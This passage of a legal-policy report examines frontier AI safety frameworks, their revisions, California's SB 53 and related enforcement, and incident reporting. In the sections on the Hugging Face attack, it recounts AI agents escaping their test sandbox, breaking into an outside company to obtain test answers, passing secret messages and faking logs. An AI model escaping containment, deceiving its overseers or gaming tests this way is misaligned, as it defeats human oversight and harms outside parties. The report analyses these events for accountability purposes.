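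People disagreed about whether the old policy had been a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He noted that earlier versions had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those commitments, and that breaking them would make future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance.

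*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, narrowly favours being honest about constraints over keeping commitments that the company won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Karnofsky's point is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how much weight to give the next voluntary commitment, which the company would have the same right to revise.

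#### What Anthropic's account left out

Anthropic announced the loss of the pause commitment openly, and that change dominated the coverage. The omissions were elsewhere. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and left out 27. Among the changes missing from its account were these:

- Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a defined threshold.
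- Its commitments on security audits moved, in looser form, to the compliance framework.
- Anthropic used to run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. It announced the new schedule of Risk Reports without mentioning that these triggers had gone.

Anthropic had also changed the pause commitment earlier, with less notice. In its original 2023 policy, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of that revision.

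If California's justification duty had applied to version 3.0, Anthropic would probably have met it easily. Its account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count and explained at length why the company had changed its approach, though even a long and candid explanation can omit dozens of specific changes.

### The missing versions of Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which California can enforce, is harder to check than its voluntary policy. Anthropic published four versions of the framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, only the latest was still on its portal, with a changelog covering all four.

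In the entry for version 1.1, from March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". It did not say there whether any tier had become easier or harder to reach, so only someone who had saved the December text could find out.

This gap also affects the argument over whether the framework is strict enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of the company. Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53. Neither list shows whether the first compliance framework was stricter on internal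 deployment than the current one.

California's section does not expressly require a company to keep old versions of its framework online. Its five-year retention rule covers only information the company has redacted. But an investigator looking into a model released in January 2026 would need the framework in force that month, so a company should at least keep its own dated copy of every version.

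Anthropic keeps better public records of changes to documents that the law does not require than of changes to its compliance framework. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) links to every earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of former goals and the dates the company set, completed and removed them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report. The company could presumably keep similar records for its compliance framework with little effort.

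### Justifications, changelogs and redlines

Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework shows how much the form of disclosure matters. The changelog describes the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The table shows how the same change would look in each form.

| Form | What a reader would see | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
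| Justification | Microsoft wanted to align with its legal obligations | What changed |
| Changelog by theme | Microsoft adjusted its update cadence | Whether reviews became more or less frequent |
| Redline | "Six months" deleted, "twelve months" inserted | The reason, and whether the change is important |
| List of each change with its direction | Reviews move from every six months to at least every twelve, which is weaker | The reason |

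California requires the first of these and the new text. Under the EU Code, a changelog must explain "how and why" the framework changed, and Zhu argues that an entry as general as Microsoft's would satisfy this requirement. The AI Office could reasonably read "how" more strictly, since a changelog that omits the direction of a change hardly explains how the framework changed.

A redline is the most reliable of the three forms now in use, because a company can't leave a change out of it by accident. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, and it did so for five of the eight revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In April 2026, Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor clarifications and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced all 61 commitments in that revision and found five material changes: four weakened commitments and one new one. The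 redline showed all five, but Anthropic's two written summaries did not clearly identify two of them, one about how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports and one about which internal models those reports must cover. Anthropic may be right that none of the changes was significant, but the redline let outsiders judge that.

A redline is less useful when a company rewrites its whole framework, as Anthropic did for version 3.0. Almost every line would be marked, and readers would still have to work out which deleted promises had reappeared in other words. Anthropic did not publish a redline for that version.

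### Should companies have to list every change?

Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu says a redline would satisfy this duty mechanically, but it would not quite do so, because a redline does not separate material changes from editorial ones or identify their direction. For the April revision, Anthropic published nothing that stated the direction of the two changes its summaries had missed.

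The statistical support for the proposal is modest. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, with a correlation of −0.58 across the eight pairs. But a company that changes more has more to list, and when Zhu compared the number of items with the number of changes, the correlation shrank to −0.13. Itemised accounts had a strict rate of 61% and narrative ones 70%, a gap that could be due to chance. No company in the study attempted a complete list, so the data can't show how one would work in practice. The better argument for the proposal is that readers can't hold a company to a commitment if they don't know it has changed.

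The duty looks workable. A company would have to state whether each change was material and in which direction it went, and the coders in the study agreed most closely on these two judgments, although they were all Claude models following the same rules. Unlike the coders, the company also knows what it meant to change. Even the largest revision in the study would have produced a list of only 86 entries.

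The harder problem is that the company would be classifying its own changes. It could call a loosened threshold a clarification, or hide a few serious changes among dozens of trivial ones. Its lawyers might resist labelling anything "weaker" because a regulator or a court could use the admission against it. A company might also keep an outdated rule, or make fewer commitments in the first place, to avoid reporting later that it had weakened one. That would be a real drawback, since frameworks need to change as the models do.

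A smaller requirement would avoid most of these difficulties. A legislature could require companies to keep every superseded version online and publish a redline with each revision, so that readers can judge for themselves whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework. This would take little effort and would make the earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance framework available again. The legislature could then require a list of changes only when a company rewrites the document so thoroughly that a redline doesn't help.

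In the EU, the AI Office receives each update and can compare the versions, but the public can't if a company publishes only a summary. In Illinois, auditors will check from 2028 whether companies follow their own frameworks. They should also ask for earlier versions, because they can't tell from the current text alone which commitments a company has weakened.

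## What can happen to a company that breaks or misstates its framework?

Once a large frontier developer publishes a framework in California, the state can penalise it for failing to follow the text and for making false statements about it. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives four grounds for a civil penalty:

- failing to publish or send a required document that complies with the law;
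- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The last ground requires neither a false statement nor any harm. Suppose a developer wrote that two outside teams would test every model for weapons knowledge, then released a model that only one team had tested. The state could seek a penalty even if the model was safe. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so a harmless breach should cost less than a dangerous one.

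Only large frontier developers face this penalty. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk still breaks the law, but the state would have to punish it under another statute.

### False statements and good faith

California law bans any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the documents the law requires, so a false statement in a blog post or an executive's interview could also break the law.

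Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive tells a conference that the company tests every model before staff use it, but engineers skipped the tests on one model. If the chief executive believed the claim but had never asked anyone to check it, the statement was made in good faith but was probably not reasonable. If the compliance team had checked the records, but an engineer had falsified them, the company would have a much better defence.

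The exception covers only statements. A company that misreads its own framework in good faith may be excused for saying it complied, but it has still failed to comply. Its good faith could at most lead a court to set a lower penalty.

### Who can impose penalties, and how large they are

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York also leaves enforcement to its Attorney General and gives private parties no right to sue under the act. The maximum penalty there is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also relies on its Attorney General, who from 2028 can ask for an auditor's yearly findings on whether a company followed its framework.

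Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so when the provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives the Commission misleading information, or refuses access to a model. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost far more than the fine. The Act gives individuals no right to sue a provider for damages.

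A signatory to the EU Code that departs from its framework does not automatically break the AI Act, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission has to show that the company failed to meet a duty in the Act itself, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company can also break the Act while keeping every promise in a weak framework. California's penalty for non-compliance, by contrast, depends on what the company promised.

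For a company with €2 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €60 million, because that exceeds the €15 million floor. The table shows how many violations of other laws, each at the maximum penalty, would add up to the same amount. It treats a euro as equal to a dollar and includes California's general Unfair Competition Law, which the state used against OpenAI in November 2026.

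| Law | Maximum penalty | Violations needed to reach 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | 1 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million each | 21 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million each | 60 |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 each, per defendant | 24,000 |

The gap between the maximum EU and California penalties grows with a company's turnover. At €40 billion in turnover, the EU maximum would be €1.2 billion, while the maximum for one California violation would still be $1 million.

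#### How a court might count violations

California's penalty section does not explain what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer promises an outside evaluation before every release, then releases four models in a year without one. In each system card, it claims to have followed its framework. A court could count these events in several ways:

- one broken commitment, for a maximum of $1 million;
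- four releases that each broke it, for $4 million;
- four releases and four false statements, for $8 million;
- every day that each model stayed on sale, which at 100 days per model would come to $400 million.

The third way of counting violations fits the text best, because the section lists non-compliance and false statements as separate grounds. Daily counting is the hardest to defend. A neighbouring statute on AI-generated content, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, expressly makes each day a separate violation, with a penalty of $5,000. SB 53 has no such rule, and a developer would argue that lawmakers left it out on purpose.

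The way a court counts violations can affect the total penalty more than the maximum per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The company owed $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, a count based largely on how many marketing communications it had sent out. A state that proved an AI company had misled its customers could argue for a similar count under the Unfair Competition Law.

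### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but applied the associated safeguards.

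According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework called for special protections at this level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said neither its tests nor its internal experts had found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

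The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the group doubted that OpenAI could rule out autonomy in the new one. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

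The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have followed, so the accusation remains unproven. If OpenAI's reading was wrong, the company broke its framework, even if it was sincere. Whether OpenAI also made a false statement by claiming to comply is a separate question. The answer would depend on whether its reading was reasonable, and the ambiguity would help OpenAI.

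The way OpenAI clarified the rule raises another problem. If a company can narrow a general commitment with a note in one model's system card, it can avoid the duty to publish a modified framework with a justification. Amending the framework before the release and explaining the change there would be safer.

### Employees as a source of evidence

The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the rule and the classification of the model. Outsiders can't check whether companies keep many of their other commitments. For example, they can't see whether a safety team had the power to stop a release or whether anyone read the logs of a model used internally, so the state will often need evidence from employees.

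SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer must not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protections do not cover disclosures to the press.

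Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This part of the law does create a private right of action, for employees who suffer retaliation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

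Risk assessment isn't the job of most engineers and product managers, but a much older section of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state law to a government agency. Before 2026, an engineer who reported that a large developer had broken its own framework would have been reporting a departure from company policy. SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful, so an engineer who reports one to the Attorney General should now have this protection.

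New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and, unlike SB 53, protects contractors. This matters because outside testers may see a model's dangerous abilities before most of the company's staff do.

From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that companies are following their frameworks or that employees are afraid to come forward.

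### Consumer-protection law

Laws against deceptive business practices applied to AI companies before SB 53 and still do. California has used one of them in the largest case so far about the safety of frontier models.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. At the end of the month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He argued that developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing.

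California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 imposes a similar duty on developers to follow their own frameworks.

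California may have chosen the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53 partly for the remedies it allows. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to make changes, return money to those who lost it and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 also does not clearly cover a model that attacks outsiders during a test, as discussed earlier.

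The penalties for each violation are small by comparison. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The state would need to count a violation for each person a misleading statement reached, or win a court order, to have much effect on a company of OpenAI's size.

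The difference between 80 and 27 does not prove deception. OpenAI reported the larger figure itself, and IBTimes UK points out that the incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI would have misled people if it had presented the 27 as a complete list, or if the other incidents contradicted something it had said about its controls. The state says it can't judge the full extent because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted letters.

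OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. That answer may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was reasonable by industry standards, but it does not address whether its assurances were true. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when Bonta filed the suit.

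#### Other plaintiffs and the federal inquiry

Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they generally have to show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to control their systems. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

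This suit shows how a claim can get around the rule that only the Attorney General may recover SB 53's penalty. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and plaintiffs often prove that a practice was unlawful by showing that it breached another statute. A customer who could show a financial loss might argue that a developer acted unlawfully by breaking its framework. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to keep enforcement with the state, but SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty for the Attorney General, which leaves some room for the customer's argument.

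California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, which sets the penalties for false advertising, allows district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys to sue, as well as the Attorney General. An exaggerated safety claim in a launch post could therefore lead to a case from an office with no role under SB 53.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over consumer claims about ChatGPT when California filed, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These cases concern harm to individual users, including children, rather than catastrophic risk. But in one, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that the product was safe. A plaintiff could make the same kind of claim about a safety framework.

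The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has also opened an inquiry into AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The FTC does not need to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, and federal law has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Such an order could make a safety promise harder to withdraw than it is under SB 53, because the company could not escape the order by publishing a new framework.

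### Claims by investors

A company that sells shares takes on further risks. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic filed an amended registration statement for a public share offering. In that statement, which the non-profits quote in their complaint, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act, investors can sue a company over a materially untrue statement in the registration statement for shares they bought. The company generally can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith. If it repeated an inaccurate sentence from its safety framework in the registration statement, it could be liable to investors for a mistake that SB 53 would excuse. Investors could recover only if they had lost money, and the company could try to show that something else caused its share price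 to fall.

Federal law also prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling shares, and this can cover statements made anywhere, including in a framework or system card. Under this rule, investors must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. An internal memo warning that a safeguard had failed would be strong evidence if it was written a week before the company publicly praised that safeguard.

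Many safety claims are opinions, such as the conclusion that a model's remaining risk is low. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached it. A company that calls a risk low after two days of testing should say how long it tested.

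### Do enforceable promises lead companies to promise less?

The threat of penalties may lead companies to make fewer and vaguer promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 in effect asks a company only to choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it. A company that still worries about penalties can choose a plan that commits it to little.

OpenAI's documents partly support this argument. In February 2026, critics could compare GPT-5.3-Codex with a rule that linked a level of cyber ability to particular safeguards. The compliance framework OpenAI published in May has no such link, so the same accusation would be harder to make under it. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change, such as needing one document for both California and the EU.

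Vague wording can also protect a company in court. In 2017, a federal appeals court held that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics was too aspirational to support a securities fraud claim, even though its chief executive had broken the code. The ruling gives lawyers good reason to prefer "we aim to" over "we will" when they draft a framework.

The wider evidence is less clear about whether the threat of penalties is the main reason for weaker promises. In Zhu's small sample of framework revisions, the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly once California's law applied. It should have risen if penalties were the main reason. But the comparison leaves out any promises that companies never made because they expected the law.

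A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and a developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can change its framework and publish a justification within 30 days. The risk of a public accusation, a subpoena or a delayed share offering is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

Vague language also gives a company limited protection. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on general assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments. A statement listing which environments were isolated and which were not would have been harder to call misleading. The state's nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created and doesn't depend on any promise, so a company can't avoid that kind of claim by publishing less.

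Companies therefore have good legal reason to describe their current practices exactly, but they also have an incentive to promise less about future conduct, such as pausing or hiring outside testers. Regulators can reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum of detail, as New York has begun to do. California's Attorney General could also ask for lower penalties when a company discovers a breach, discloses it and corrects it promptly. The statute leaves room for this by tying the penalty to the severity of the violation. Lower penalties would make specific promises less risky for companies that intend to keep them.

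## How do legal and product teams prepare for a release?

Neither the state laws nor the EU Code prescribes a release procedure, so each company has to design its own to meet its duties. The order of the steps matters because early decisions determine how much work follows. For example, if a team decides that an update is too small to count as a modified model, nobody will write a transparency report for it.

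Companies' own governance documents mainly explain who judges a model's risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board. These documents can't show that a particular release followed the process.

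Law firms such as Davis Wright Tremaine and Goodwin have focused on what the statutes require. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* suggests compliance measures, with input from lawyers at five firms. It analysed the New York amendments while they were still bills, so a team using it should check each measure against the final text.

The steps below combine the two kinds of material. No regulator has endorsed them as a procedure.

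### From the training run to the decision

The first task is to record how much computing power the model took to train. For a language model, engineers often use this estimate, in which parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the state threshold. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, making it a frontier model. Engineers should therefore update the record after every later round of training. This model would have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 about a ninth of the way through its main training run.

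The finance team supplies the revenue figure, which includes affiliates. For a release in March 2027, the relevant year is 2026. Those accounts may not be final by March, so a company with revenue close to $500 million should prepare as if it were a large developer.

Next, the product team lists everything that has changed since the last release, such as further training, new tools or looser filters. Someone outside the team decides whether those changes count as a substantial modification under the framework, and signs the decision. A decision that no report is necessary needs particularly careful reasons, because no published document will show how the company reached it.

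The legal team then maps the duties by jurisdiction, starting with where the first outside users will be and when they will get access. California's SB 53 may apply even to a company based elsewhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the law, unlike New York's act, does not require any link between the model and the state. New York also requires developers to provide corporate information through a registration programme, and Illinois requires a disclosure statement starting in 2027. The team should confirm both requirements well before launch day.

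#### Owners and evidence

A framework is usually a long prose document, which is hard to check as a whole, so the compliance lead can break it into separate commitments and give each one an owner with the authority to carry it out. Someone other than the owner should check the result. Some commitments, such as limits on access to model weights, apply all year, and others apply only before a release.

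The owners put their proof in an evidence file. The entries below are hypothetical.

| Commitment | Owner | Evidence | Problem to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for help with biological weapons before release | Head of biosecurity testing | Results, test settings and the exact version tested | Engineers retrained the model after the test |
| Use an outside evaluator | Head of external testing | Agreement, record of access and the evaluator's report | The evaluator had access only to a version that refuses dangerous requests |
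| Restrict access to model weights | Head of security | Access logs and approvals | Someone made an exception without recording it |
| Obtain senior approval before release | Chief risk officer | Dated decision, reasons and any dissent | Customers had access before the approval |

Developers often continue training a model until shortly before launch, so it matters exactly which version was tested. If engineers change how the model responds to dangerous requests after a test on Monday, the result may be a poor guide to Friday's version. The owner can rerun the test or explain in the file why the earlier result still holds.

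Lawyers may worry about keeping a detailed file because it could help a plaintiff, especially if it records a warning that managers ignored. But without records, a company would struggle to show that it kept a commitment, or that it had reasonable grounds for a statement that turned out to be false. Starting in 2028, Illinois auditors will also ask for proof. The sensible compromise is to record facts and decisions, and to send requests for legal advice separately.

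#### Claims, redactions and approval

Before release, a reviewer should check every public safety claim against the file, including those in the system card, launch post, help pages, sales material and executives' talking points. The team should narrow or remove any claim the file doesn't support. For example, "We test every model before staff use it" might become "We tested this version for the four risks in our framework before release."

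The check should also cover claims about how the company tests its models, which are at issue in California's suit against OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised "more isolated" test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Before OpenAI repeats that promise in a system card, a reviewer would need to know which environments changed, how, and when.

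A redaction log should record the removed text, the legal ground for removing it, the explanation readers will see, and how long the company must keep the original. Someone other than the person who writes the log should also approve it, because the author of an embarrassing passage has a reason to call it a security risk.

The approver needs to see the gaps in the evidence as well as the conclusions. Besides approving or refusing a full release, the company can release the model to fewer users or without its riskiest functions. After the approver signs, the web team publishes the report and confirms that the page works before engineers open access to the model. The company should save a dated copy of every document, including the framework in force on the day of release.

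Monitoring starts as soon as the model is available. Users, outside researchers and company staff need a way to report problems, and someone with the authority to restrict the model and call the lawyers must be on duty at weekends.

### Which incidents must a developer report, and when?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition covers four kinds of event:

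- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

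Only the last of these can happen without physical harm or catastrophic damage. If a thief stole the weights of a company's most powerful model, these laws would not require the company to report the theft unless someone was hurt.

California's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* gives a developer 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, developers must report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

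Under New York's rule, a company can't delay the 72-hour deadline by postponing its formal decision. Suppose an engineer finds proof on Thursday that a model has falsified its logs, but the lawyers first discuss it on Saturday. The developer arguably had a reasonable belief on Thursday, so the 72 hours would end on Sunday. Staff should record when they learned each fact, and the company should train them to alert the legal team at once.

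The first report can be short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description of the event, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Developers can amend the report as they learn more. In California, they file through an online portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, but officials can share them with other parts of government.

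### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The agency's view of the law does not bind a court.

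The attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software from the internet, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in, partly by using stolen credentials.

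Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Whether it does is legally less clear than Snow's statement suggests.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published the results of an outside investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring. Snow spoke before the investigators published their findings.

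The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI much. The statute excludes only behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, and OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. There is no sign that OpenAI designed it to make models deceive the company or attack a real business. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading therefore fits the text better than KQED's report that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

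The hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a court could reasonably decide either way. Arnold and Llerena argue that a break-in with limited damage is far less severe than mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a serious accident more dangerous. But the definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and about 700 agents took part in this attack without any human directing them.

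A developer facing a similar incident might have to decide whether to report it before the evidence is clear. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly connected its models to the attack, so a 15-day deadline would have ended by 5 August at the latest. The investigators published about three weeks after that deadline. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the law makes a developer establish facts such as deception before it must report, when reporting is meant to help officials find those facts.

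In a borderline case, filing a report is usually safer, because the report is short and confidential and the developer can explain why it doubts the law applies. But Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet, and too many marginal reports could make the serious ones harder to find. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the decisions California still has to make.

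The state has little way of knowing how many incidents developers have decided not to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### A worked example: a release in March 2027

In this hypothetical, a large frontier developer that has signed the EU Code releases a model in California, New York and the EU on Monday 15 March 2027. The developer materially changed its framework on 1 March. On Saturday 20 March, it learns of an incident that is reportable in all three places.

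Under the EU Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Date | What is due | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
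| 8 March | Updated framework to the EU AI Office | 1 March + 5 business days |
| 15 March | Transparency report in California and New York; EU Model Report and public summary of training data | Day of release |
| 21 March | Notice to an appropriate authority in California and New York, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 20 March + 24 hours |
| 22 March | EU report, if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure | 20 March + 2 days |
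| 23 March | New York incident report | 20 March + 72 hours |
| 25 March | EU report, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 20 March + 5 days |
| 30 March | EU report, for a death | 20 March + 10 days |
| 31 March | New framework text and justification in California | 1 March + 30 days |
| 4 April | California incident report; EU report for other serious harm | 20 March + 15 days |
| 5 April | Full EU Model Report, if the company sent an interim version on 15 March | 15 March + 15 business days, before allowing for Easter holidays |

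The New York date is correct only if the 72 hours run from discovery on 20 March. If staff had enough information to form a reasonable belief on 18 March, the deadline would be 21 March. The company should also record the time of discovery, because a report on an incident discovered at 9 a.m. on Saturday is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

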